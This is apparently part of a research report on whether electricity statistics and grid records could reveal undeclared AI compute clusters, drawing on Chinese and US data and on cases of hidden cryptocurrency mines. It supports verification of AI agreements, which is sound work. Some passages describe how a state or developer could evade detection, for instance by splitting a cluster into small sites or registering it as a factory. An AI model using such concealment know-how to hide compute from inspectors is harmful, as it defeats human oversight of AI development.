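### How the figures are compiled

China's National Energy Administration (NEA) releases total electricity consumption two or three weeks after each month ends. The National Bureau of Statistics (NBS) publishes electricity output at about the same time, with January and February combined because the Lunar New Year can fall in either month. The China Electricity Council, an association of power companies, collects data from grid companies and generators and publishes quarterly analyses with some provincial growth rates. Many provinces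 also release their own totals, and yearbooks with full provincial energy balances follow a year or more later.

The NEA series counts all electricity consumption, while the monthly NBS series counts output only from industrial firms with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan, which leaves out rooftop solar and other small producers. In 2025, consumption was 10,368 TWh and output in the NBS series was about 9,716 TWh, a gap of 652 TWh, or a steady 74 GW. At 0.4 yuan per kWh, a producer would reach the revenue threshold with a steady output of about 6 MW, so a power station built for a 100 MW cluster would be counted if it sold its power and filed the required reports.

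In the United States, the Energy Information Administration runs ten electric power surveys, including annual and monthly surveys and one daily survey (EIA, 2025). The monthly sales figures come from a sample of utilities and appear with a lag of about two months. Final annual figures, which cover all utilities, follow in the autumn of the next year. These surveys generally sort customers only into residential, commercial, industrial and transport categories (Grist, *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring*).

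### Rounding and revisions

China normally publishes monthly electricity consumption to the nearest 0.1 TWh. A 100 MW cluster uses 0.072 TWh in a 30-day month, which is less than that increment. Growth rates have one decimal place, and 0.1 percent of China's annual consumption is 10.4 TWh, or a constant load of 1.2 GW. A 1 GW cluster might therefore leave the published national growth rate unchanged. Provincial growth rates are sensitive to smaller loads, since 0.1 percent of consumption is about 100 MW in Guangdong and 12 MW in Qinghai.

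The extra day in February 2024 added about 27 TWh to China's electricity consumption, as much as three 1 GW clusters use in a year.

Revisions are a bigger problem. Comparing NEA's published growth rates with the growth calculated from its published totals gives an estimate of their size. If the published rate is lower, NEA must have used a higher figure for the earlier year than the one it originally published.

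| Year | Published consumption | Published growth | Growth between published totals | Implied change to the previous year's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8,313 TWh | 10.3% | 10.7% | +25 TWh (2.9 GW) |
| 2022 | 8,637 TWh | 3.6% | 3.9% | +24 TWh (2.8 GW) |
| 2023 | 9,224 TWh | 6.7% | 6.8% | +8 TWh (0.9 GW) |
| 2024 | 9,852 TWh | 6.8% | 6.8% | +1 TWh (0.1 GW) |
| 2025 | 10,368 TWh | 5.0% | 5.2% | +22 TWh (2.6 GW) |

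Because the growth rates are rounded, each figure in the last column is uncertain by about 5 TWh. The changes for 2023 and 2024 may therefore not be real revisions. The other three changes are too large for rounding to explain, and NEA probably made them because it had received late data or widened its coverage. Each is more than twice what a 1 GW cluster consumes in a year.

The difference is larger in the NBS output series. Its published totals rose by 3.2 percent between 2024 and 2025, but NBS reported growth of 2.2 percent. NBS calculates growth on a comparable basis, while the set of firms above the revenue threshold changes each year. Subtracting the 2024 total from the 2025 total gives 89 TWh more growth than the official rate implies, equivalent to a steady 10 GW.

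### How large a cluster is in each place

The next table uses approximate annual totals for 2023 (Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Ningxia and Qinghai), 2024 (Guangdong, Virginia and Ireland) and 2025 (China and Texas). Texas means the ERCOT grid. The growth ranges are also approximate and cover the years since 2021. Where the total has grown since the year shown, the shares are now slightly smaller.

| Place | Annual use | Average load | Yearly growth | 100 MW as a share | 1 GW as a share |
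|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 10,368 TWh | 1,184 GW | 4–10% | 0.008% | 0.08% |
| Guangdong | 912 TWh | 104 GW | 0–14% | 0.10% | 1.0% |
| Texas (ERCOT) | 488 TWh | 56 GW | 3–9% | 0.18% | 1.8% |
| Inner Mongolia | 480 TWh | 55 GW | 1% to over 10% | 0.18% | 1.8% |
| Guizhou | 180 TWh | 21 GW | 0–10% | 0.49% | 4.9% |
| Virginia | 140 TWh | 16 GW | 3–6% | 0.63% | 6.3% |
| Ningxia | 139 TWh | 16 GW | 8–12% | 0.63% | 6.3% |
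| Qinghai | 102 TWh | 12 GW | 7–16% | 0.86% | 8.6% |
| Ireland | 32 TWh | 3.6 GW | 2–5% | 2.8% | 28% |

An extra load of 1 GW would be obvious in Ireland's total consumption, and it would roughly double a normal year's growth in Virginia, Qinghai or Ningxia. In Guangdong, consumption grew by 13.6 percent in 2021, hardly at all in 2022 and by 8.0 percent in 2023, so the extra percentage point from 1 GW would not be noticeable. A load of 100 MW would stand out only in Ireland.

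The shares assume that the cluster runs for the whole year. If a 1 GW cluster opened in Guizhou on 1 October, it would add about 1.2 percentage points to growth in the first year and 3.7 in the second. Monthly figures would show the full 4.9 percent sooner, but they vary more with the weather and holidays.

An unexpected rise could also come from a new or reopened aluminium smelter. Smelting takes about 13,500 kWh per tonne, so a smelter producing 500,000 tonnes a year draws an average of 770 MW. Several of the western provinces that want data centres also have smelters. An analyst would have to rule out this cause before treating the rise as evidence of a cluster.

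### Predicting a year's growth

Detection depends on how far growth departs from what an analyst would expect. The China Electricity Council's forecasts give a rough measure of this. At the start of each year, it predicted national growth of 5 to 6 percent for 2022 and about 6 percent for each of the next three years. Actual growth was 3.6, 6.7, 6.8 and 5.0 percent. The typical error was about 1.2 percentage points, or 14 GW. Multiplying this error by 2.8, as in the earlier detection formula, gives a smallest detectable load of about 40 GW.

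An analyst studying a past year would make a smaller error because the weather and industrial output would be known. But even if the error fell to 0.3 points, the detection limit for China would be about 10 GW.

American forecasts also change by several gigawatts. In January 2026, EIA expected US electricity use to grow by 1 percent that year and 3 percent in 2027, according to Rigzone's *EIA Launches Pilot Studies to Assess Data Center Energy Demand*. By September it expected about 2 percent in both years, according to Walton (2026), *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027*. The forecast for 2026 therefore rose by roughly one percentage point in eight months, which is about 40 TWh, or a steady 4.6 GW.

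Places that use less electricity have much lower detection limits. If an analyst could predict growth with a standard error of one percentage point everywhere, the limit would be 2.9 GW in Guangdong, 1.5 GW in Inner Mongolia, 570 MW in Guizhou, 450 MW in Virginia or Ningxia, 325 MW in Qinghai and 100 MW in Ireland. One point is probably too optimistic for Qinghai, where a few industrial plants make up much of the demand. With an error of three points, its limit would be almost 1 GW.

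A 1 GW cluster split into ten 100 MW sites, each in a different Chinese province, would be below the detection limit in every province and in the national total.

### Are China's figures reliable?

The limits given so far assume that any errors in the figures are unintentional. Researchers have found serious problems in Chinese energy statistics, although mostly in the figures for coal.

*The gigatonne gap in China's carbon dioxide inventories* (Guan et al., 2012) calculated the country's emissions twice, from national energy statistics and from the sum of provincial ones. The provincial total for 2010 was 1.4 billion tonnes higher, about as much carbon dioxide as Japan emitted in a year. Coal accounted for much of the difference. Coal statistics depend on reports from many mines, traders and factories, and coal can sit in a stockpile or change hands several times before anyone burns it.

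In 2014 and 2015, after a national economic census, China raised its coal figures for earlier years, some by as much as 17 percent. The government made the revision itself, which suggests that the original error came at least partly from poor coverage of small firms. A large error in an official energy series can therefore last for a decade.

Electricity figures have a better reputation than economic output figures because grid companies meter and bill electricity use. According to a leaked American diplomatic cable, Li Keqiang, later China's premier, said in 2007 that he judged his province's economy by electricity use, rail freight and bank lending because its output figures were "man-made". *Juking the Stats?* (Wallace 2016) found that provinces reported unusually high economic growth relative to their growth in electricity use when their leaders were due to change jobs. This is what one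 would expect if officials exaggerated output to win promotion but left the electricity figures alone.

That evidence shows only that electricity figures are harder to manipulate than economic output figures, or that officials had less reason to manipulate them. But in 2012, the *New York Times* quoted executives who said that local officials had pressed power stations to overstate their output to hide an economic slowdown. The statistics bureau rejected the claim.

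Energy-saving targets gave officials the opposite incentive, to underreport consumption. In 2010 and 2021, some local governments cut off power to factories, partly to meet such targets. They would have had less need to do this if they could easily have falsified the electricity figures. This is fairly good evidence that a provincial government can't freely change its electricity total, probably because the data come from grid companies it doesn't control. It is much weaker evidence about the central government, which owns the largest grid companies and would be more likely to hide a strategic AI cluster.

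### Would manipulation leave traces?

The main argument that falsification would be detected is that electricity figures have to agree with many others. As with hourly demand, a government that removed a 1 GW cluster from a province's consumption would have to adjust generation, exports or losses to match. If it lowered coal-fired generation, it would also have to lower coal use or make the power stations look less efficient. Listed power companies publish their output, and neighbouring provinces record the same electricity trade, so the altered figures could conflict with those records.

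These mismatches would be hard to detect because they would be small. A Chinese coal plant burns roughly 300 grams of standard coal per kWh, so a 1 GW cluster would need about 2.6 million tonnes a year. That is less than 0.1 percent of the coal China burns, and past revisions to coal data have been more than a hundred times larger. Outside analysts have found manipulation, or strong signs of it, where it was large or repeated across many provinces, whereas a single subtraction of 1 GW is small and isolated.

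A mismatch also doesn't show which figure is wrong. In *What Is Happening to China's GDP Statistics?*, Rawski (2001) pointed out that official figures showed economic output growing by almost 25 percent between 1997 and 2000 while energy use fell by almost 13 percent. He took this as evidence that China had exaggerated its growth. The statistics bureau later revised the energy data, largely to include coal it had missed, and the revised figures show energy use rising by about 8 percent. China may still have exaggerated its growth, but a good part of the mismatch came from errors in the energy figures.

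None of these checks would catch a cluster that the government billed as a factory, because the totals would be correct. China's more detailed statistics include a category for information services, whose electricity use grew by about 17 percent in 2025, but a hidden cluster would appear there only if somebody classified it honestly.

### Ireland's count of data centres

Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) publishes the metered electricity use of the country's data centres as a separate series. The CSO produces it by identifying which meters in the network operator's data belong to data centres. Their consumption rose from 1,238 GWh in 2015 to 6,334 GWh in 2023 and 6,969 GWh in 2024, when they used 22 percent of all metered electricity.

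Ireland's data centres drew an average of about 800 MW in 2024, so a single 1 GW cluster would more than double that figure. A 100 MW cluster would also be easy to see, because the data centres' average load grew by 121 MW in 2023 and 72 MW in 2024. Another 100 MW would have roughly doubled that growth in either year, but would have added only 2.8 percent to national consumption.

A cluster registered as a factory wouldn't be in the data-centre series, but subtracting that series from the total still makes the cluster easier to find. CSO also reports dwellings separately, and these use about 28 percent of metered electricity. Subtracting both leaves half of the total, an average of 1.8 GW. A disguised 100 MW cluster would add 5.5 percent to this remainder, twice what it would add to the total. The remainder may also be easier to predict because it excludes the fastest-growing part of demand.

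The series has two weaknesses as a verification tool. It depends on the CSO having a good list of data centres, and it misses on-site generation because it measures only electricity that passes through the network's meters. Some Irish data centres have gas connections and can generate their own power, so an inspector would want to compare the series with gas sales to the same sites.

### American estimates without a count

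The United States has far more data centres than Ireland but no equivalent series. The usual source is a model from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. According to the Congressional Research Service, the model puts data centres' 2023 consumption, excluding cryptocurrency mining, at about 176 TWh, or 4.4 percent of the national total. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard et al., 2026) updates the model and projects 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8 percent, with scenarios from 9.5 to 15.3 percent. It multiplies shipments of computing equipment by estimated electricity use per device, then adds simulated electricity use for cooling. A secret cluster whose servers were bought through ordinary channels could be counted in this total without anybody knowing where it was.

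Another method is to locate data centres and estimate their electricity use from their power capacity. A Harvard-led study in *Nature Sustainability* did this for 403 very large US sites. Grist reports an estimate of about 82 TWh a year, and TechRadar's *So much for green AI* gives the range as 68 to 99 TWh. The difference between the two ends of that range is equivalent to an average load of 3.5 GW. The study left out sites that run on dedicated off-grid gas, which are among the most important for anyone looking for a hidden cluster.

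The same study attributes 15.5 percent of Virginia's electricity sales to data centres. Grist notes that Dominion Energy, the state's largest electricity seller, reported that data centres made up 28 percent of its own Virginia sales in the previous year. The estimates may be compatible, because the two shares have different denominators and the study covered only very large, verified sites. If the higher share applied to the whole state, the difference would be about 2 GW. Dominion can measure its share directly because it bills the customers.

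Company reports don't supply the missing data. Maksimov cites a 2024 review of 13 major AI data-centre operators, in which only Google disclosed the electricity use of its AI hardware and only Meta and Apple regularly reported data centres separately from the rest of the company. Contracts with utilities are often confidential, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (*Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers*, 2026).

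### The planned US survey

EIA ran voluntary pilot surveys to learn how to measure data centers' energy use properly. The agency's head told Reuters that EIA had little visibility into the industry (*US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use by data centers*). In an April letter to Senator Warren, EIA (2026) said that the pilot data would not be official statistics. It planned a second round in at least three more states and expected to finish both rounds by 30 September 2026, before developing the mandatory survey.

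EIA then proposed an annual Data Center Energy Consumption Survey, Form EIA-872, on 27 November. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that it would cover every data centre with computing equipment designed for at least 1 MW, and that EIA expects about 1,400 responses a year. The public can comment until 26 January 2027. EIA plans to run the survey in 2027 and ask about the previous year, but the form still needs approval from the White House budget office. Voltgrid News found no published results from the pilots, and EIA didn't state in the notice whether answering would be compulsory, despite what it had told the senators.

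The 1 MW threshold would cover each of the 6 MW sites that Scher and Thiergart describe. A campus whose buildings share power and cooling would also have to report, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). But EIA would publish only aggregated national statistics, so outside readers would not get a list of sites. The survey would collect annual data, although the senators' March letter, released by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, had also asked for hourly and peak consumption.

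It's unclear how complete the count would be. TechRadar cites general estimates of about 5,000 data centres in the United States, more than three times the expected number of responses. Many of these data centres may be smaller than 1 MW, and the estimates may use different definitions. An owner who wanted to hide a site would also have a reason not to answer.

Congress has meanwhile approved a second way of counting in the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The act requires EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, the annual survey of utilities' sales, according to 商傳媒. The House passed it by 249 votes to 176 on 1 December, according to Down To Earth's *US House passes bill to fast-track energy projects, limit environmental scrutiny* (2026), and it went to the president for signature.

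The count would be much more useful for verification if utilities reported as well as data-centre owners. If utilities in a state reported selling 30 TWh to data centres in a year and the owners reported buying 25 TWh, the missing 5 TWh would equal a steady load of 570 MW. The two groups might have used different definitions, but EIA would know there was a discrepancy to explain. If the owners instead reported using more than the utilities had sold them, the difference might be on-site generation.

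Both surveys would still depend on somebody recognising a data centre. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) explains that the reporting section in the version of the bill released in September covered customers whose main purpose is to house computing equipment, and excluded computers that are ancillary to another business. The owner of a cluster inside a large industrial site could try to claim this exclusion.

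A rule based on size would be harder to avoid. According to 商傳媒, federal regulators have approved a rule requiring utilities to list customers of 50 MW or more in a register of large loads, including on the PJM grid. If the register includes every customer of that size, a 100 MW cluster would be on it even if its business were falsely described. An inspector with access to the register could then visit sites whose stated business didn't fit their electricity use. The 6 MW sites would be too small to appear.

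## Large loads that records revealed or missed

The detection limits given so far come mostly from calculations and studies of ordinary demand. Recorded cases give some idea of how detection works in practice. Most involve cryptocurrency mines, which are buildings or shipping containers full of specialised computers that earn Bitcoin and similar currencies by solving numerical puzzles. Like AI clusters, mines use a lot of electricity around the clock, but many are much smaller.

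### Kazakhstan in 2021

When China cracked down on cryptocurrency mining in 2021, many miners moved to Kazakhstan for its cheap coal power. The Government of Kazakhstan's *In the next five years, new stations with gas generation* describes a briefing that autumn at which the energy minister said electricity use had risen 7 percent in a year. He cited KEGOC, the state-owned grid operator, and blamed the increase on mining.

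The final figure was lower than the minister's 7 percent. The Government of Kazakhstan's *О проблемах теплоэнергетики в Казахстане* (2022) puts consumption in 2021 at 113.89 TWh, an average of 13 GW and 6.1 percent more than in 2020. Growth had previously averaged 2 percent a year, so the additional 4.1 percentage points amount to 4.4 TWh, or a steady load of about 500 MW. The minister's early figure would have implied about 610 MW, and the difference between the two estimates is as much as a small AI cluster draws.

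An analyst who could predict Kazakhstan's growth with a standard error of one percentage point would have a detection limit of about 340 MW, and so would probably have noticed the rise. With a standard error of 1.5 points, the limit would be about 515 MW, slightly more than the rise.

The 500 MW is an average over a year in which miners kept arriving. If they arrived at an even rate, they had added about 1 GW by December. bne IntelliNews cites local estimates that mining drew more than 1.5 GW by late 2021, two-thirds of it for "grey" miners operating illegally, but doesn't give the method behind them. Some of that mining predates 2021, so the figures are roughly compatible. Recovery from the pandemic may also explain part of the growth.

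Power shortages drew attention to the miners' electricity use. According to the Parliament of Kazakhstan's *Депутатский запрос* (2021), a written question from one of its members, households and businesses had rolling power cuts in November, and the country had to import expensive electricity from Russia. The government also blamed frequent power-station breakdowns, so the shortages alone didn't show how much electricity the miners were using.

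### From a national total to 34 sites

Regional data gave the authorities a rough idea of where to look. Consumption in the southern zone rose by 12 percent, and the Parliament of Kazakhstan's *Депутатский запрос* (2022) describes overloading on the high-voltage lines that carry power there from the north. But the sites that inspectors shut down in a large search in February 2022 were all in four regions outside the southern zone. Miners operated across the country, and the northern regions probably had enough other demand to make the miners there less noticeable.

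Teams from the energy ministry and the police stopped 34 illegal sites with a combined load of 202 MW between 18 and 20 February, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Alikhan Smailov instructs to take decisive action against grey mining*. The sites averaged 5.9 MW, almost exactly the size that Scher and Thiergart judged too small to be useful for finding secret data centres. Inspectors on the ground evidently could find sites of this size, though the announcement has no details on what led them to each one.

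The Government of Kazakhstan (2022) told parliament in January that earlier checks had cut off another 120 MW. If the two figures don't overlap, inspectors had disconnected about 320 MW within roughly half a year of the minister's briefing, or about a third of the 1 GW that grey miners were supposedly using.

According to the same reply to parliament, the grey miners were hard to find because they bought electricity through local supply companies and so didn't need a permit from KEGOC. The government proposed to review the permissions that utilities had issued for new connections and disconnect customers whose activity didn't match their contracts. An inspector would need the same check on large customers for any misdescribed load, and Kazakhstan was still planning it months after noticing the problem.

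The grid operator, KEGOC, could do little by itself to find mines. In November 2021, a government inspectorate found containers of mining equipment near a 500,000-volt substation. KEGOC said the containers stood on the premises of a transformer maintenance company with a declared capacity of 0.3 MW, and belonged to a firm that got its power through that company. KEGOC added that it had no legal right to inspect businesses to look for mines.

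### Households that used as much as a city

Narikbaeva reports in *Authorities Uncover KZT 9 Billion Illegal Power Supply Scheme to Mining Farms* that for two years, power companies in the East Kazakhstan region secretly sold miners electricity meant for households and social facilities. Financial investigators and the security service then exposed the scheme. The article gives the amount as more than "50 megawatt-hours" and compares it to the annual use of a city of 50,000 to 70,000 people.

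Those two statements can't both be right. For a city of 60,000 people:

50 MWh ÷ 60,000 = 0.8 kWh per person per year

50 MW × 8,760 h ÷ 60,000 = 7,300 kWh per person per year

The first result would run an electric kettle for less than half an hour. The second is close to Kazakhstan's national average of about 6,000 kWh per person, which includes industry. The reported profit of 9 billion tenge also fits only the larger amount. It works out at about 10 tenge (roughly 2 US cents) per kWh if the miners drew 50 MW for two years, but 180,000 tenge per kWh if they used 50 MWh in total. The investigators almost certainly meant 50 MW. (The government's briefing on power stations makes a similar slip when it gives the draw of a single mining machine as 2.5 to 3 kWh instead of kW.)

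A load of 50 MW is only 0.4 percent of Kazakhstan's average demand, so national statistics would not have revealed it. District figures for household consumption might have, since a steady 50 MW is far more than a small town's homes use. But somebody outside the power companies would have had to see those figures and ask about them. The article doesn't say what prompted the investigation.

Smaller mines also operated for a long time under false descriptions. Orda.kz's *Three Astana Residents Fined for Illegal Cryptocurrency Mining Operation* describes a mine of 1,257 machines that posed as an engine-processing centre for two years. At 2.5 to 3 kW each, the machines would have drawn 3 to 4 MW. Tengrinews.kz's *Mining farm was uncovered in Astana* adds that the operators owed 25.3 million tenge for electricity, which suggests the utility metered and billed the site without recognising it as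 a mine.

News reports can make such sites sound bigger than they are. *Illegal bitcoin miners almost left a Kazakh town without electricity*, a Tengrinews.kz headline, refers to a site where police seized just over 150 pieces of equipment. If all of them were mining machines, they drew less than 0.5 MW.

### Estimates from Iran, Malaysia and Kyrgyzstan

Iran cut most internet access during its war with Israel in June 2025. The head of Tehran province's electricity distribution company reportedly said afterwards that demand had fallen by 2,400 MW because more than 900,000 illegal mining machines had gone offline. That is about 3 percent of Iran's summer peak demand of around 80 GW.

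This accidentally tested how much power mining used, because a mine can't earn money without an internet connection. But the war also closed workplaces and drove people out of Tehran, which would have reduced demand even without mining. The two figures also imply 2.7 kW per machine, close to the rated draw of a typical model, so someone may have calculated one from the other. And a fall in total demand doesn't show where the machines were.

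In late 2025, Malaysia's energy ministry estimated that power theft by miners at nearly 14,000 properties had cost the national utility about 4.6 billion ringgit since 2020. At roughly 0.45 ringgit per kWh, this is 10 TWh, or an average of about 200 MW, a little over 1 percent of demand in peninsular Malaysia. Each property would have used only about 15 kW on average. The utility has reportedly looked for such sites by metering local substations and comparing the readings with customers' bills, the same method used to find unaccounted-for energy. The ministry's estimate includes only discovered sites, so it leaves out theft at any others.

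Kyrgyzstan's regulator has figures for cryptocurrency mines that operate openly. Akchabar's *The Financial Market Regulation reveals how much electricity miners consumed in 2024–2025* (2026) reports that they used 213.3 GWh in 2025, which is an average of 24 MW and 1.1 percent of the national total of 19.3 TWh. Consumption exceeded 20 GWh a month from May to September and then fell to zero in December, when the two official mines were shut for the winter.

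The stoppage removed nearly 30 MW of load from a grid that averages 2.2 GW. An analyst with only the national total would probably have missed it, because winter heating raises demand by much more. The two mines have a capacity of 30 MW each, but on average they used only about 40 percent of it in 2025, so estimates of consumption based on capacity alone can be much too high.

### How the United States counted its mines

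Cryptocurrency mining had been expanding quickly since 2019, but EIA could not determine mining's electricity consumption from its existing surveys of U.S. utilities and power stations. EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) therefore estimates it in two other ways.

The first started with the whole world. Researchers at Cambridge estimate how much electricity Bitcoin mining uses by combining the network's total computing power with assumptions about which machines are profitable. Their range for 2023 was 67 to 240 TWh. EIA multiplied this by the US share of Bitcoin mining, about 38 percent in January 2022, the latest month available:

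67 TWh × 0.38 = 25 TWh

240 TWh × 0.38 = 91 TWh

These figures equal 0.6 and 2.3 percent of US electricity use. The difference between them equals a steady load of 7.5 GW, so this method couldn't have revealed whether the country had several extra gigawatt-scale mines.

It also relied on information that doesn't exist for AI, because a developer has no need to publish any evidence of a training run. Bitcoin's public transaction ledger lets anyone estimate the network's total computing power, and groups of miners have supplied data on their members' locations. The same kind of data put Kazakhstan's share of that computing power at about 18 percent in October 2021.

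For the second estimate, EIA compiled a list of 137 mines from trade publications, company financial reports, news articles, internet searches, and mining companies' replies to letters from members of Congress. It found the maximum electricity use of 101 of them, which totaled 10,275 MW, or 2.3 percent of the country's average demand of about 450 GW. If those 101 mines ran at 80 percent of that maximum, they would use about 70 TWh a year. EIA based the 80 percent figure on information from only a few facilities.

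The 101 mines average more than 100 MW each, which makes many of them as large as the smaller AI clusters. Yet EIA found them through published sources, and it had both a location and a capacity for only 52 of the 137 mines on its list. A mine whose owner avoided publicity could easily be missing from the list.

National consumption figures would have been little help in detecting mining. If mining had grown from almost nothing to 70 TWh between 2019 and 2023, it would have added an average of less than half a percentage point a year to US electricity use. EIA's forecast for 2026 changed by about twice that much within eight months.

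Power-station data did show some of the mines once EIA knew which stations to check. Press articles and company reports linked mining to five small power stations in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania. EIA's generation survey showed that their combined output had risen sharply from 2021 and that they were using a growing share of it on site. If a cluster's owner restarted an underused power station and completed the forms honestly, the same survey would probably show it. But EIA used the data to confirm press reports, and an analyst without such reports would have to work out which of thousands of power stations had changed for an unusual reason.

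Two of the largest Bitcoin mines occupy a former aluminium smelter in Rockdale, Texas. Their operators say each can draw up to 500 MW. From electricity data alone, an analyst could easily mistake them for a reopened smelter.

Many Texas mines reduce their load when prices or demand peak, some of them through a programme that enlisted up to 1,530 MW of large customers. These reductions make the mines easier to study because, like clock changes, they let an analyst repeatedly compare demand before and after. An AI cluster that runs constantly would not allow this comparison.

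Two years after EIA's count, Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed better tracking of existing and proposed mines as an option for the federal government.

### A small utility with very large customers

Data centres can show up clearly in a small total, as they do at Umatilla Electric Cooperative in eastern Oregon. The table uses figures from the 2017, 2021 and 2024 editions of the Oregon Public Utility Commission's *Oregon Utility Statistics Book*.

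| Year | Total sales | Commercial and industrial | Households | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2,131 GWh | 1,650 GWh | 182 GWh | 2.3% |
| 2021 | 4,887 GWh | 4,342 GWh | 175 GWh | 2.9% |
| 2024 | 8,432 GWh | 7,891 GWh | 182 GWh | 1.9% |

Total sales almost quadrupled in seven years, while the number of customers rose by only 12 percent. Commercial and industrial sales grew by 6.2 TWh, or about 710 MW of average load. Growth this large is obvious without a statistical test. That increase is about a tenth of Oregon's electricity sales in 2024 and 0.16 percent of national sales.

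The loss rate, by contrast, would not have revealed the data centres. It rose and then fell below its original level because the utility metered and billed the new load. Between 2017 and 2024, the increase in losses was less than 2 percent of the increase in sales. The rule that extra load loses energy at twice the average rate would have predicted a larger increase in losses, but it assumes an unchanged network, and Umatilla was building new substations for its data centres.

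None of this was secret. OPB's *Kotek’s push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon* (2026) says that Amazon began building in the area 15 years ago and that eastern Oregon now has more than 50 data-centre facilities. The utility knew about the load before it arrived. According to CoBank's *Earning the business by demonstrating network value*, large customers must give the utility a forecast for their first three years and update it quarterly once connected. Data centres now make up 80 to 85 percent of the utility's load.

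Someone with only the sales tables could have traced the growth to one utility's territory but not identified its cause, because data centres are in the same "commercial and industrial" category as factories and shops. Other records would also have shown the growth without explaining it. The cooperative's spending on purchased power rose from $78 million in 2017 to $523 million in 2024, and States Newsroom's *Data centers are driving demand for gas from Northwest utilities, reports find* (2026) says that the cooperative has had to buy more electricity from gas and coal plants.

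The growth has also made Umatilla a better place to hide a cluster. An extra 100 MW would have increased the utility's annual sales by 41 percent in 2017, but by only about 10 percent in 2024. By then, commercial and industrial load was growing by an average of 135 MW a year, so an undeclared 100 MW cluster would look like another expansion of a known site.

### When 1,500 MW disappeared

A sudden change in load is much easier to notice than a gradual one. On 10 July 2024, equipment failed on a 230,000-volt line in the eastern United States, and about 1,500 MW of data-centre load dropped off the grid. NERC, which oversees the North American grid's reliability, described the event six months later in *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, without naming the state. The grid operator PJM places it in Dominion's service area in Virginia.

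Repeated attempts to reconnect the failed line caused six brief voltage drops within 82 seconds. Some data centres had equipment that counted such drops and switched to backup power after about three in a minute. At the third drop, roughly 1,260 MW of load left the grid together and stayed off for hours, because staff had to reconnect the sites by hand.

Grid frequency, normally 60 cycles a second, rose to 60.047 because power stations were suddenly producing more than customers were using. It took about four minutes to settle. Voltage also rose, and operators had to switch off equipment to bring it down. They saw the loss of load at once but hadn't expected it, and they learned the detailed cause from the data centres' owners.

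The 1,500 MW was about 1.7 percent of PJM's average demand, far below the minimum of about 4,300 MW that a 90-day comparison of PJM's totals could detect. Operators noticed it anyway because ordinary demand changes very little within a second.

Frequency also helps an outside observer because it is nearly the same across the whole connected grid. A recorder plugged into a wall socket hundreds of kilometres away could have detected the July event. But it could not detect a load that was running steadily. Assuming the same response, the sudden loss of a 100 MW cluster would have changed the frequency by only about 0.003 cycles a second, which ordinary variation would easily hide.

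About 1,500 MW of load dropped off again in the Dominion area in February 2025. On 22 July 2026, a line failure led to the largest such loss in PJM's history, when total load fell by 3.8 percent, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. The first data centres to disconnect caused voltage to rise, which made a second group disconnect.

A grid operator could use such events to look for undeclared clusters by checking which substations lost load after a fault and when it came back. This would identify places to inspect, but the loads there would not necessarily be data centres. NERC says that mines and oil and gas facilities have caused similar losses elsewhere, and its *Incident Review* (2026) examines the same behaviour in cryptocurrency mines. The owner of a hidden cluster could also make such losses less likely by choosing less sensitive protection settings, at some risk to the equipment.

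### How representative are these cases?

The main cases differ greatly in what first revealed the load and how anyone located it.

| Case | Load | Average demand on the grid | First sign | Time until located | What located it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan, 2021 | About 500 MW over the year | 13 GW | National consumption and shortages | Several months, and only in part | Inspections |
| East Kazakhstan | About 50 MW | 13 GW (national) | Not reported | Two years | Criminal investigation |
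| US mines | 10,275 MW maximum at 101 sites | 450 GW | News and company reports | Up to several years | The same reports |
| Umatilla | About 710 MW of growth | 240 MW in 2017 | Customers' own plans | Known in advance | The utility connected it |
| Virginia, July 2024 | 1,500 MW | 89 GW (PJM) | Frequency and voltage | Known in advance | The utility connected it |

No outside analyst in these cases found a secret site from electricity statistics alone. Kazakhstan is the closest case because an unusual national electricity total preceded the searches, but the government also had power shortages to explain and inspectors who could enter buildings.

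The biggest problem with this evidence is that it leaves out every load that nobody found, so it can't provide a detection rate. If ten 50 MW mines had operated in East Kazakhstan and investigators had exposed one, the public record would look the same as if there had been only one. The two-year delay also comes from a scheme that was caught, and more successful schemes may still be running.

Two separate searches of the same area could give a rough estimate of how many sites both missed. Suppose one team finds 34 sites, another finds 30, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found 10 of the first team's 34 sites, or 29 percent. If its 30 sites are also 29 percent of all sites, there are about 102 in total, and the teams have found 54 of them. The estimate of the total would probably be too low, since a site well hidden from one team is likely to be hidden from the other.

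Most of the illegal miners were also hiding from their own government, which could order utilities to open their accounts, send police to a site and disconnect it. A foreign observer looking for a state's secret cluster would have none of those powers, and the state would be helping to hide the cluster. The East Kazakhstan scheme comes closest to this because the power companies were involved, but even there the national authorities wanted to expose it.

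In Kazakhstan, thousands of miners connected to the grid without anyone planning enough generation for them, and the resulting power cuts gave officials a strong reason to investigate. A government that built a cluster would probably build or reserve enough generation for it, so there might be no shortage to prompt an investigation.

In other respects, a large AI cluster would be easier to find than these mines. The illegal sites that inspectors shut down in Kazakhstan in February 2022 averaged 6 MW, and the Malaysian ones were often no bigger than a shop or a house. Miners could spread out because their machines work almost independently. A cluster of 100 MW or more in one place needs a high-voltage connection and a lot of cooling equipment, which gives inspectors and satellite analysts much more to look for. Kazakhstan struggled to find hundreds of megawatts of scattered mines, but that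 is better evidence about an AI developer that splits its computing among many small sites than about one that builds a single large cluster.

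## Clusters of 100 megawatts to a gigawatt set against these limits

Most of the detection limits so far come from invented regions, metering faults and cryptocurrency mines. Five AI data centres, ranging from about 170 MW to more than 900 MW, better show what the limits mean for the sites that an AI agreement would cover. All five are publicly known, so the question is which electricity records would have revealed each one, and how soon, if nobody had announced it.

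### Five sites and their power

Epoch AI, the research group that maps large AI data centres, estimates each site's *IT power*, the most that its servers and network equipment can draw. It often counts the cooling units in satellite images and works out how much heat they can remove. It then compares the result with permits and company statements. According to its *Methodology*, an estimate should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time.

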